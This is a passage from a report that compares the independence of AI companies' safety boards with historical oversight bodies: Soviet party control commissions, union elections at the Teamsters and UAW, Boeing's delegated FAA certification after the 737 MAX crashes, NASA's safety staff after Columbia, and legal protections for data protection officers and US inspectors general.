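On paper, this gave the commission far more independence than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members the chief executive appoints and can overrule. But the commissions had to rely on the staff of the committees they were checking. Their duties also included strengthening the party's "unity and authority" and combating unfounded rumours that brought it into disgrace, which a leader could use to describe a great deal of criticism.

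In October 1920, a month after the conference created the commission, the Politburo gave it a role in handling critics. The Politburo adopted a draft by Lenin that recommended a "special task" for the commission. It was to take a careful, individual approach to members of the opposition who had suffered a "psychological crisis" after career setbacks, and help find them congenial jobs. The draft was kind in tone, but it treated opposition as a personal problem that the commission could cure. According to Baron's *Central Control Commission*, critics attacked the commission in 1921 and 1922 for helping to suppress factions in the party.

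#### Lenin's plan for a larger commission

In *How We Should Reorganise the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection* (January 1923), Lenin proposed a much stronger commission. The congress would elect 75 to 100 new members, all workers and peasants, with the same rights as Central Committee members. A set number would attend every Politburo meeting, and they would normally receive the documents at least a day in advance. He wrote that nobody's authority, including the General Secretary's, should stop them from asking questions and checking documents.

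He also wanted to combine the commission with the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection, which checked the work of government offices. He proposed cutting the inspectorate's staff to 300 or 400 carefully chosen and highly paid people, some of whom would support the commission's members. This would have reduced the commission's dependence on the staff of party committees.

The plan dealt well with access to information but did little about how members were selected. New members would go through the same party screening as candidates for the Central Committee, so the people who managed that screening could influence who joined. The congress of April 1923 enlarged the commission and merged it with the inspectorate. Baron describes the new head, Valerian Kuibyshev, as a loyal supporter of Stalin. The commission grew from 7 members in 1922 to 195 by the end of 1927, which made it a valuable source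 of votes for whoever controlled it.

Stalin's side used the commission's votes against the opposition. Getty (1997), in *Pragmatists and Puritans*, counts thirteen joint meetings of the commission and the Central Committee in the 1920s, at which those votes added to Stalin's majority. The commission was officially neutral in political disputes, but the leadership defined dissent as a breach of discipline, which the commission was responsible for punishing.

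#### Inspectors under local and central control

The local commissions lost their independence to local leaders. Local party organisations elected them, but in practice the party committees controlled who won. By the late 1920s, Getty writes, many commissions did little more than carry out minor tasks for the committees they were supposed to police.

In 1933 the control commission and the inspectorate in the Western Region, around Smolensk, still handled more than 29,000 complaints. Control commissions also reversed between half and three-quarters of the expulsions that members appealed, so ordinary members could get a remedy against a corrupt or unfair official. But these cases rarely threatened the people who controlled the commissions. A safety board might likewise correct hundreds of small problems and never oppose the executive over an important launch.

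In 1934 Stalin replaced the old commission with a Party Control Commission directly under the Central Committee. Getty argues that the main aim was to free inspectors from local bosses, since Stalin already dominated the central body. Moscow now appointed the regional inspectors, who answered only to Moscow. They could criticise a regional secretary, who had no power over their jobs, but they depended completely on Stalin. If an AI company's chief executive appointed a safety reviewer to each product team, the reviewers could likewise be independent of their team's manager but no freer to oppose the chief executive.

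The inspectors also had an incentive to find offences, because their superiors judged them by how many investigations and expulsions they produced. Regional secretaries were judged by harvests and factory output. The collusion models predict false alarms under similar incentives, when an owner pays monitors for warnings that nobody can verify. Leonid Paparde, the inspector sent to Smolensk in 1935, saw hidden enemies everywhere. The regional secretaries resisted the inspectors, and by 1938 the leadership had largely given up on the commission as an inspection agency.

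### Michels on paid officials

Robert Michels, a German sociologist and former member of the Social Democratic Party, tried to explain in a 1911 book why officials come to dominate even parties that believe in equality. A large party can't settle everything at mass meetings, so it employs people to run its newspapers, funds and campaigns. These officials gain knowledge and skills that ordinary members lack. Most members are happy to leave the work to them, and many feel grateful to leaders who have served for years.

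The officials also have more to lose than other members. A metalworker who has spent ten years running a party office may be unable or unwilling to go back to the factory, so losing an internal election means losing a living and a position in society. Michels thought that leaders in this situation come to confuse their own interests with the organisation's, and to treat criticism of themselves as an attack on the party.

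Robert Michels called the tendency of organizations to fall under the control of a small group an "iron law of oligarchy". His examples came mostly from European socialist parties, which he studied because they should have been the hardest places for a small group to take control, and he found the same pattern there. But examples from similar parties can't establish a law without exceptions, and he had recently become disillusioned with the movement he was describing.

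His argument helps explain why the Soviet secretaries might have defended the appointment system without orders from Stalin. It also suggests that new leaders would face the same temptations, so replacing a dominant leader may not be enough.

### A union with two parties

The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers and was the subject of a 1956 study by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman. The union had two lasting parties, and members chose between their candidates by direct vote. Members regularly voted leaders out of office, which was very unusual in an American union.

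Part of the explanation was that an officer who lost an election could return to the print shop without a ruinous fall in income or status, because printers were well paid and respected. Michels's former metalworker had no such option, and so had a much stronger reason to hold on to office by any available means.

Printers also spent a lot of time together outside work. Many worked nights, and they formed clubs and sports teams that the union's leaders did not run. Members could talk about union politics there and learn to organise. Large, self-governing local branches let the opposition hold office and build a reputation while the other party controlled the national union.

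The three sociologists did not expect many other unions to develop the same system, because few had these conditions. Their explanation is also based mainly on one union, so it is hard to tell which conditions were essential. But it suggests that an organisation can make opposition easier by reducing what people lose when they fall out with the leadership, and by leaving them free to find allies without the leadership's permission.

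### The Teamsters before and after 1989

The Teamsters, a large American union of truck drivers and other workers, provide an unusually direct test of whether delegates share the opinions of the members they represent. Until 1989, convention delegates elected the union's president. Most delegates were local officers or staff, and the national leadership could give cooperative local officers extra paid posts.

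In 1986 the Teamsters' president, Jackie Presser, faced federal charges of racketeering and embezzlement. Delegates at the union's convention re-elected him by 1,729 votes to 24. Some delegates may have thought the charges were unfair, but a vote that lopsided suggests very few felt able to oppose him.

In 1988 the US Justice Department sued the union under an anti-racketeering law, alleging that organised crime controlled its leadership. The two sides settled in March 1989 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. Under the decree, members would now elect convention delegates by secret ballot. The delegates would nominate candidates for the top posts, and any candidate backed by at least 5% of delegates would go on to a direct secret vote of the whole membership. Court-appointed officials would supervise the election and investigate corruption.

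In 1991 Ron Carey, a reformer, won the support of only about 15% of the delegates at the convention. Six months later he won the presidency with about 48% of the members' votes, against two candidates from the old leadership. The delegates and the members were judging the same people in the same year, so changes in the union over time can't easily explain the difference. Carey had several more months to campaign before the members voted, and fewer than a third of them did, but the convention would almost certainly have chosen someone else.

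The low threshold for nominations mattered as much as the final vote. If candidates had needed the support of half the delegates, Carey would never have appeared on the members' ballot. Similarly, if a safety board's members needed a majority to take a serious disagreement to outsiders, the board would give a small group of dissenters very little help.

Direct elections didn't solve every problem. Carey narrowly won again in 1996, but election officials overturned the result because his campaign had illegally benefited from union money. They also barred him from the rerun. A jury later acquitted him of lying about the scheme. James P. Hoffa, the son of an earlier Teamsters president, won the rerun in 1998 and stayed in office until 2022. A challenger came within about three percentage points of beating him in 2016.

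The government and the union agreed in 2015 to end the decree over five years but keep direct elections. In 2021 Sean O'Brien, who had broken with Hoffa, beat Hoffa's preferred successor by about two to one. Direct elections let members remove a leadership that the delegates supported, but only about one member in seven voted, and the union needed outside supervisors to discover how Carey's campaign had raised its money.

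### The United Auto Workers and its outside board

The United Auto Workers (UAW) also elected its leaders at a convention, and one group, the Administration Caucus, controlled the union from the late 1940s until 2023. Unlike many of the old Teamsters delegates, the UAW's delegates had to win local elections. But the national leadership controlled many desirable staff jobs, so ambitious local officers had good reason not to oppose it.

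In 1957 the union created a Public Review Board of outsiders, such as law professors, judges and clergy. Union members who lost an appeal to the executive board could take many kinds of cases to the review board, whose decisions were binding. Most unions were unwilling to go nearly this far. The outsiders did not depend on the union for a living, although its president nominated them, subject to approval by the executive board and the convention.

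The board protected individual members, but it didn't prevent a major corruption scandal. Federal investigators found that senior officials had taken money from a training centre financed by a carmaker and had spent members' dues on villas, golf and cigars. Two former presidents pleaded guilty in 2020. The review board mostly decided cases that others brought to it and had no large staff of investigators to search the union's accounts. A safety board of respected outsiders could have the same weakness if it waits for employees to complain.

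A consent decree in January 2021 gave the United Auto Workers a court-appointed monitor for six years and required a vote on how to choose the union's leaders. Later that year, about 64% of voters chose direct elections. In the first direct election, Shawn Fain defeated the sitting president, Ray Curry, in a run-off that ended in March 2023. Fain won by 483 votes out of about 138,000 cast, with around a million members and retirees eligible to vote.

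The new system ended more than seventy years of control by one caucus, but the new president still clashed with the officer who oversaw the union's finances. In June 2025 the monitor found that Fain had retaliated against Margaret Mock, the secretary-treasurer, by leading the removal of some of her duties in 2024 after she applied the spending rules strictly. Mock kept her office because the members had elected her and Fain couldn't dismiss her, but he could still reduce her responsibilities. The monitor, whom Fain had not appointed and could not remove, could investigate and publish the findings.

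An executive who can't remove a safety board member may still be able to take away the member's other projects, staff or access. Rules that protect only the member's seat would not prevent this.

### Delegates and safety board members

There appears to be no detailed published study applying this history to the safety boards of AI developers. The two settings differ in important ways, some of which make the comparison misleading.

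SAG members have no vote to give the chief executive in return for their seats, so the circular flow does not describe them. They have less power than the Soviet delegates, who could in theory have voted Stalin out. OpenAI's directors fit the circular flow better. Sam Altman sits on the Foundation board that appoints the company's directors, so he can help choose people who will later judge his performance. At Anthropic, the trustees choose their own successors and a majority of the directors, so the chief executive has no formal role in selecting them.

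An AI researcher can also take valuable skills to another employer. A Soviet party secretary had no rival party to join, and Michels's metalworker had lost touch with the old trade. The researcher is more like a printer, who could leave union office for a good job. Unlike the printer, though, the researcher may have to give up a large amount of unvested stock to leave.

Unlike a party or a union, a company does not claim to be a democracy. Teamsters members could reasonably say that their leaders had taken away their right to choose who led them. An employee can't make the same complaint when a chief executive appoints a committee of advisers, because executives normally appoint their advisers. Michels's findings are therefore relevant only when the company presents the committee as a check on the person who appointed it, and they don't show that the appointment itself is illegitimate.

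Direct elections also helped in the unions because the members were the people corrupt leaders were cheating. But a vote among an AI company's employees would leave out most of the people a dangerous model could harm.

The largest difference between these cases and an AI company is coercion. Trotsky's supporters risked expulsion from the only legal party, and under Stalin many later went to prison or were executed. Some critics of the old Teamsters leadership faced violence. A researcher at an AI company might lose a job, some shares and some friends. Stalin's later control of the party therefore doesn't show how far salaries alone make people obey.

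The winter of 1923–24 is a fairer comparison than the years of terror. The secret police already existed and other parties were illegal, but opposition leaders could still speak at meetings, publish articles and win votes in Moscow. The leadership defeated them largely through its control of appointments, the press and the selection of delegates. An executive has similar powers over a staff committee, such as choosing its members and deciding what the rest of the company hears about its objections.

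Companies also have no equivalent of the printers' second party. In that union, a member who criticised the president could join an organised group that had its own candidates and might win the next election. Critics in the Soviet party lost that protection when the congress banned factions in 1921. Members of a staff committee who object to a launch usually have no such group to join, and the executive may see an attempt to form one as disloyalty.

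## Surveys and inquiries into safety staff at Boeing and NASA

About 1,000 Boeing employees do part of their work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. They check whether Boeing's designs and aircraft comply with the law, while Boeing pays them and manages their careers. Since 2016, these employees have answered surveys about whether managers put pressure on them. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) are in a similar position, but no comparable survey of an AI developer's safety committee appears to be public.

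### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing's aircraft

The FAA authorises companies to run units of employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. Congress has let the government delegate such work since the 1920s, and Boeing joined the present system in 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel that Congress had ordered, explains that when acting for the FAA, these "unit members" are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it.

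If Boeing's engineers redesign part of a fuel tank, they have to show that the new design meets FAA rules, and a unit member then approves or rejects their evidence. The unit member may be a senior engineer in the same department. The FAA can keep a decision for itself, but Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* (2022) reports that over 90% of the work on large aircraft is delegated to such units.

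Unit members have one clear advantage over the SAG, which is that Boeing's chief executive can't approve a design if they reject the evidence for it, though Boeing can take its case to the FAA. A manager may still find a more agreeable unit member. Boeing's definition of "undue pressure" includes shopping around for a member who will reach the result management wants, and using salary planning to threaten or bully members.

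### The 2016 survey

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. A whistleblower later gave the company's slides on the results to the House Transportation Committee, which published them. Of the 523 people who replied, 39% agreed that they had perceived "potential undue pressure". Four-fifths of that group had perceived it more than once, though only 4% said it happened frequently.

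The replies on reporting were more mixed. About 90% of respondents were comfortable raising the problem with their own managers and 82% were confident that the process would deal with it, but 29% worried about the consequences of making a report. Since 82% and 29% add up to 111%, at least 11% must have been confident in the process and still worried about the consequences.

Accounts of the survey have often made the 39% figure sound worse than the survey justifies. Committee staff later wrote that these employees believed they had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than the survey's finding that they perceived pressure that might be undue. A tight deadline that one engineer resents may seem normal to another. The survey also offered no neutral answer, so undecided people had to pick a side. On the other hand, Boeing ran the survey itself, and employees who feared their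 managers may have given reassuring answers or none.

The FAA interviewed about 50 unit members between August 2016 and January 2017 and found no unaddressed cases of undue pressure. This is consistent with the survey, because the FAA was looking for unresolved cases, and some members wrote in their survey comments that they dealt with pressure themselves. Neither the survey nor the interviews show whether anyone approved a design they should have rejected.

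According to Boeing's slides, conflict was most likely when the same engineers devised cheaper ways of proving that a design met the rules and then approved the results as unit members. The company often asked its best engineers to do both. Even without pressure from a manager, these engineers had to judge their own work. Boeing suggested having someone else devise the methods.

### What investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes

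Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months, collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen formal interviews. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA.

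Some people inside Boeing had known about the danger. A company document from March 2016 records a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to runaway MCAS commands. Boeing rated the outcome "catastrophic" because the pilot could no longer control the aircraft's speed. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee documented several cases in which unit members failed to give the FAA information that could have made the MAX safer. In some of these cases, a member raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass it on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough.

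Fear may explain some of this silence, but there may be other reasons. Almost all the members surveyed in 2016 said they knew how to report undue pressure. A procedure for reporting pressure was little use to an engineer who felt none and thought telling colleagues was enough. Boeing also had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the ten-second result. A safety board therefore needs rules on which findings its members must report, as well as protection for members who report them.

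Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the MAX factory, wrote to every Boeing director on 19 February 2019 to warn of exhausted workers and poor quality control. He received no reply, and the second crash happened less than three weeks later. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash. But his experience shows that access to directors does little good unless they are required to reply.

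The FAA's own staff also had trouble standing up to Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Letters in the committee's hearing record show that an FAA team rejected Boeing's safety assessment of lightning protection for the 787's fuel tanks on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed three days later, the two sides met, and the FAA office accepted Boeing's position on 1 March, a week after the rejection. The office gave a technical reason, that Boeing had applied the same method consistently since the 787's original certification, so the letters alone don't prove that anyone gave in to pressure.

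A survey of the FAA's safety staff by Mitre, a nonprofit research organisation, suggests that pressure was common. *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers* reports employees' accounts of companies complaining to senior FAA leaders or to Congress when safety staff got in their way. Only a quarter of the more than 7,000 people Mitre asked replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. Boeing did not pay these employees and could not dismiss them, but their government salaries did not protect them from their own managers.

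The internal documents are strong evidence of what people at Boeing knew about the MAX. But an inquiry that starts from two crashes can't show how often unit members stopped a dangerous design or what share of them would have kept quiet.

### Why the regulator relied on insiders

The FAA did not have enough engineers to do the work itself. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with that money, the FAA would have struggled to recruit people who knew Boeing's aircraft as well as the engineers who designed them.

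The system's record before 2018 is also some evidence in its favor. No passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, when company employees did most of the certification work on new aircraft. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control all contributed, so little of this record can be credited to delegation. But if the system had routinely approved unsafe designs, there would probably have been more crashes.

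The research on company directors found similar difficulties among outsiders who have to rely on the company for information. The shortage of expertise is a good reason to use Boeing's engineers, but a much weaker reason to let Boeing's managers choose which engineers act for the FAA and set their pay.

### The 2020 law and later surveys

Congress kept delegation but changed some of its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new unit member whom a company selects. The law also bars supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with unit members, and the FAA can fine those who do. Interference includes harassment, threats, other blatant attempts to influence a decision, and giving members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.

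The FAA can use its right to approve members to reject an unsuitable candidate, although Boeing still proposes the names. The ban on interference should deter open threats, but it would be much harder to prove that a slightly smaller pay rise was interference. Congress also required the FAA to provide advisers for unit members. Tom Galantowicz, who led Boeing's unit, told Aviation Week that every member now had at least one named person at the FAA to contact.

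Even before the new law, the FAA had some power to act. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the agency sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure at its 787 factory in South Carolina, a very small sum for a company its size. The following year the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five, which probably worried the company more than the settlement did.

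Later surveys suggest that pressure has eased since 2019. The table combines figures from Boeing, Aviation Week and two press accounts: Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* and AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*.

| Year | Who ran the survey | Replies | Reported pressure, interference or lack of independence | Feared consequences or retaliation |
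|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 523 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40% or 44%, depending on the account | 37% |
| 2021 | FAA | A sample of members | 35% | No figure |
| 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 | 14% | 24% |
| 2025 | Boeing | 62% of more than 900 | Better than 2022, no figure | No figure |

The fall in perceived interference between 2019 and 2022 is large, but the two surveys are hard to compare. An outside firm ran the second one and worked with the FAA on new questions, and many people didn't reply. If 40% of those who answered in 2019 perceived interference, the true share among all members could have been between 24% and 64%. For 2022 the range is 10% to 39%. Non-response alone would explain the fall only if about half of the 2022 non-respondents perceived interference and none of the 2019 non-respondents did. That is unlikely,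 so there was probably some real improvement.

Fear of retaliation fell less. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, said that about 20% of employees at any large multinational report this fear. He thought many Boeing veterans were remembering old incidents and wanted proof that the company had changed. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called the 24% figure "a terrible result" after everything that had happened. Dostert has the better argument, because a unit member who fears retaliation may approve an unsafe aircraft, while an ordinary employee's fear mostly affects only that employee.

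### The 2024 expert panel

Over a year, the expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had made retaliation harder in 2021 by separating the management of unit members from the design engineers and business units. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first.

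Many of the remaining problems were in the details of the reorganisation:

- A unit member's company supervisor, who influenced the member's pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of the member's work for the FAA.
- Some engineers had hardly met their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones.
- Managers who decided on pay and promotions could end up investigating safety reports from their own staff.
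- Some members who had raised concerns noticed that their managers behaved differently towards them, or received new assignments that they hadn't asked for.

These are ordinary management decisions that an employer can usually justify on other grounds. A secure seat would not prevent them, as at the United Auto Workers. An AI company that wanted to protect its staff committee would have to decide who sets members' bonuses, who chooses their projects and who ranks them when it cuts jobs.

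The panel could not tell how well Boeing's reforms worked, because Boeing gave it no measurements of their effects. It also calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022, so the executives who managed these engineers had little direct financial reason to welcome a delay for safety.

The panel's findings also call for caution, because the FAA selected its members, one of whom managed an FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published report, and some employees said company lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. Lawyers commonly do this, but it may have made employees more guarded. The panel nevertheless criticised the FAA as well as Boeing. FAA staff described cases in which their managers overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's own unit members by reaching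 agreements with Boeing without consulting either group.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). SPEEA (2024), the union for Boeing's engineers, wanted a joint reporting programme with Boeing and the FAA that would protect people who spoke up. It complained that Boeing's counterproposal would limit oversight by the union and the FAA, and that members still doubted whether the company's internal reporting channels were anonymous.

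In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years and let the company resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft to fly. The FAA had taken back that task after the crashes and later production problems. By 2026 Boeing was reporting a statistically significant improvement in perceptions of interference since 2022, but had not published the percentages. Reports through its internal channel nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which Boeing attributes to growing trust. Mandatory training or more problems could also have contributed, so it would help to know what employees reported and what Boeing did about it.

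### Columbia and NASA's dependent safety staff

NASA is a government agency with no shareholders, but its safety staff had a similar problem. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

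The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that safety staff had attended the important meetings without challenging the managers' conclusions. Their offices depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not carry out their own detailed analyses. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston was responsible both for the centre's independent oversight of shuttle safety and for safety within the shuttle programme. The investigators thought that under these conditions, cost and schedule pressures could easily influence safety decisions unintentionally.

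The engineers also had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before managers would act, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The engineers could not show that it was unsafe without images of the wing. A safety committee at an AI company would be in the same position if it had to prove that a model was dangerous but could not order the necessary tests.

After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with authority across the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters, but safety work elsewhere still depended on the programmes and space centres for money. In 2003, the *Columbia* accident investigators concluded that this arrangement had not met the commission's intent.

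The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed an independent technical authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to define anomalies mattered because foam had struck shuttles many times before the Columbia accident, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a routine maintenance problem.

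### What NASA built

NASA at first gave technical authority to selected senior engineers who answered to the agency's chief engineer. In 2006 it moved much of that authority to the engineering departments of its space centres. The current system covers engineering, safety and health. Officials who hold this authority get their funding from outside the programmes they check, and they can take a disagreement up a separate chain of command as far as NASA's administrator.

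This system is a considerable improvement on the one the investigators criticised, but it is weaker than the one they proposed. NASA's rules let a programme manager proceed at risk while a disagreement is under appeal, as long as more senior officials know about it. The heads of the space centres also oversee many of the technical authorities, and their centres need work from the programmes. Central funding removes one source of dependence, but the head of a centre that often obstructs a programme may still worry about losing the centre's next project.

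NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, with its own funding from headquarters, to run independent tests and analyses. This addressed the complaint that safety staff had to rely on the programme's own figures. OpenAI's published rules give the SAG nothing comparable.

Later reviews found that the separation was hard to maintain. In 2005 an outside task group accepted NASA's plan for the new authority, but seven of its members added a sharply critical statement about the agency's leadership and engineering discipline. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the development of NASA's new moon rocket and crew capsule and found that some officials with technical authority were also responsible for cost and schedule. The Columbia investigators had warned against this combination.

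A more encouraging case came in 2024, when thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA disagreed and brought it back empty, and its leaders said that the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters had taught them to listen to dissent. The capsule landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived in it. That doesn't mean the decision was wrong, because a capsule with a one-in-twenty chance of killing its crew would be far too dangerous to use but would still usually land safely.

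NASA later investigated the flight and in February 2026 placed it in its most serious category of mishap. The investigators criticised leadership and culture as well as the hardware. The flight is therefore evidence that NASA could resist a contractor at a critical moment, but also that its decision-making had serious weaknesses.

### The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

NASA also has a permanent panel of outside advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. It has up to nine members, no more than four of whom may be NASA employees. The panel reports each year to NASA's administrator and to Congress, so the administrator can't keep its criticism inside the agency. But the members can only give advice, and the administrator appoints them.

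The panel's history before the *Columbia* accident shows why the power to appoint and remove members matters. Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told Congress in April 2002 that he had never been as worried about shuttle safety. He was concerned about delayed upgrades and ageing facilities, and did not predict the accident. After the accident, The New York Times reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants. Some of those removed believed NASA wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger people with newer skills.

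All nine members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned in September 2003, after critics in Congress had questioned the panel's effectiveness. NASA appointed new members, and a 2005 law also required the panel to report on how well the agency was carrying out the Columbia investigators' recommendations.

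## Legal protection against dismissal for internal monitors

NASA was free to replace most of its safety panel. Some other monitors have more legal protection. Their employer pays them but may remove them only for certain reasons, or only after following a set procedure.

An employer can fire a safety board member, remove them from the board but keep them in their job, or leave them in both roles but cut the money and staff they need to do the work. A law that prevents one of these may allow the others. The table compares six sets of rules.

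| Monitor | Protection of the job | Protection of the seat | Protection of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officers under EU law | No dismissal for doing the work | No removal for doing the work | Employer must provide the necessary resources |
| Data protection officers whom German law requires | Dismissal only for just cause, until a year after leaving the role | Removal only for just cause | As under EU law |
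| US inspectors general | Ends with the seat | 30 days' notice and detailed reasons to Congress | Congress sees what the inspector asked for |
| Governors of the US Federal Reserve | Ends with the seat | Removal only for cause, after notice and a hearing | The Federal Reserve funds itself |
| Staff of AI developers that signed the EU code of practice | No retaliation for informing the authorities about severe risks | No specific rule | "Appropriate" resources for people who manage risk |
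| Safety staff covered by California's SB 53 | No retaliation for reporting serious danger | No specific rule | No rule |

### Data protection officers in the European Union

Many organisations in the EU must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on handling personal data and monitors whether they obey the law. The officer is often an employee. Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids the employer to give the officer instructions about this work, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

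Like a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the officer cannot veto a project. But the officer deals directly with the regulator, while the SAG's written rules give its members no outside authority to turn to.

Under the GDPR, an employer may not dismiss a data protection officer for doing the work, but it can give another reason, such as a reorganisation. The officer then has to show that the stated reason is false. German law removes this burden for officers whom organisations are legally required to appoint. To dismiss one of them for any reason, whether or not it relates to the officer's work, the employer needs "just cause", which means something serious enough to end a contract without notice.

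#### Leistritz and the job

Leistritz, a German manufacturer, dismissed its data protection officer in July 2018, about five months after the appointment. It said it was reorganising and would outsource legal advice and data protection. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz*, the company ended the employment with ordinary notice. The German courts that first heard the case found the dismissal invalid because a reorganisation does not count as just cause.

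The company's appeal led to *Leistritz* (2022), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Germany could protect data protection officers from dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as the extra protection did not undermine the GDPR's aims. According to the law firm Wiggin, this means a national rule could not force a company to keep an officer who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or was failing to do the work.

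In the Leistritz case, nobody had to prove that the company wanted to silence its officer, and it may not have wanted to. If the law barred only dismissals meant to silence a monitor, an AI company could dissolve a team during a genuine reorganisation and dismiss an inconvenient safety board member in the process. A just-cause rule would protect that member, but it would also make genuine reorganisations slower and more expensive.

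#### X-FAB Dresden and the seat

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned a data protection officer at the chipmaker X-FAB who was removed from that role but remained an employee. He also chaired the company's works council, the elected body that represents employees in dealings with management. X-FAB removed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of a state data protection authority, and repeated the removal in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. According to JD Supra, he had also held the role for several related companies.

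X-FAB argued that nobody could do both jobs without a conflict of interest, and that this was just cause for removing the officer. The lower courts sided with the officer. SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* reports that the Court of Justice again allowed Germany's stricter rule, even where the removal had nothing to do with how the officer did the work. The court also set out a test for conflicts between roles. According to the National Law Review's summary, a data protection officer cannot hold another role that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. National courts have to apply this test case by case.

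Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for the employer, X-FAB, in June 2023, finding that chairing a works council is normally incompatible with serving as data protection officer. By then the dispute had lasted five and a half years. Strong protection against dismissal can therefore also protect someone who should not hold the post, even when a regulator wants them removed.

An AI developer would find the same test hard to meet. A research manager who decides how the company trains its models would be in roughly the same position as an officer who decides how it uses personal data. Some of the company leaders on the SAG might well fail the test.

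#### What the officers report

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities across Europe questioned data protection officers and their employers and analysed more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinated the exercise, called the results encouraging. Most officers said they received no instructions about how to do their work and that their organisations usually consulted them and followed their advice. But the authorities found some officers with too few resources, conflicting roles or no direct route to top management, all of which the GDPR is supposed to prevent.

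These answers probably make employers look slightly better than they are, since an organisation has reason to present itself well to its regulator. Comparing officers in Germany with those in countries without the just-cause rule would provide better evidence of the rule's value, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### The dismissal of US inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and misconduct inside a US government agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The president appoints the inspectors general at the largest agencies. At many smaller ones, the agency's head appoints the inspector general, much as a chief executive picks a staff committee.

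The law gives inspectors general less protection than a just-cause rule would. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), the president may remove an inspector general for any reason, but since 2008 the president has had to notify Congress 30 days in advance. In 2022 Congress also required the notice to give a "substantive rationale", with detailed reasons specific to the case. The same rules apply to agency heads who appoint their own inspectors.

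Congress also tried to stop presidents from getting around the 30-day notice period. A president can put an inspector on leave during that period only after finding that the inspector may threaten employees or the government's interests. After a removal, the acting inspector must tell Congress within 15 days what the office was working on, so that an investigation cannot be dropped without Congress knowing about it.

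For a long time, custom probably protected inspectors more than these rules did. In January 1981 President Reagan removed all 15 inspectors then in office. Both parties in Congress objected, and he renominated five of the inspectors. After that, no new president removed the inspectors on taking office until 2025.

#### January 2025

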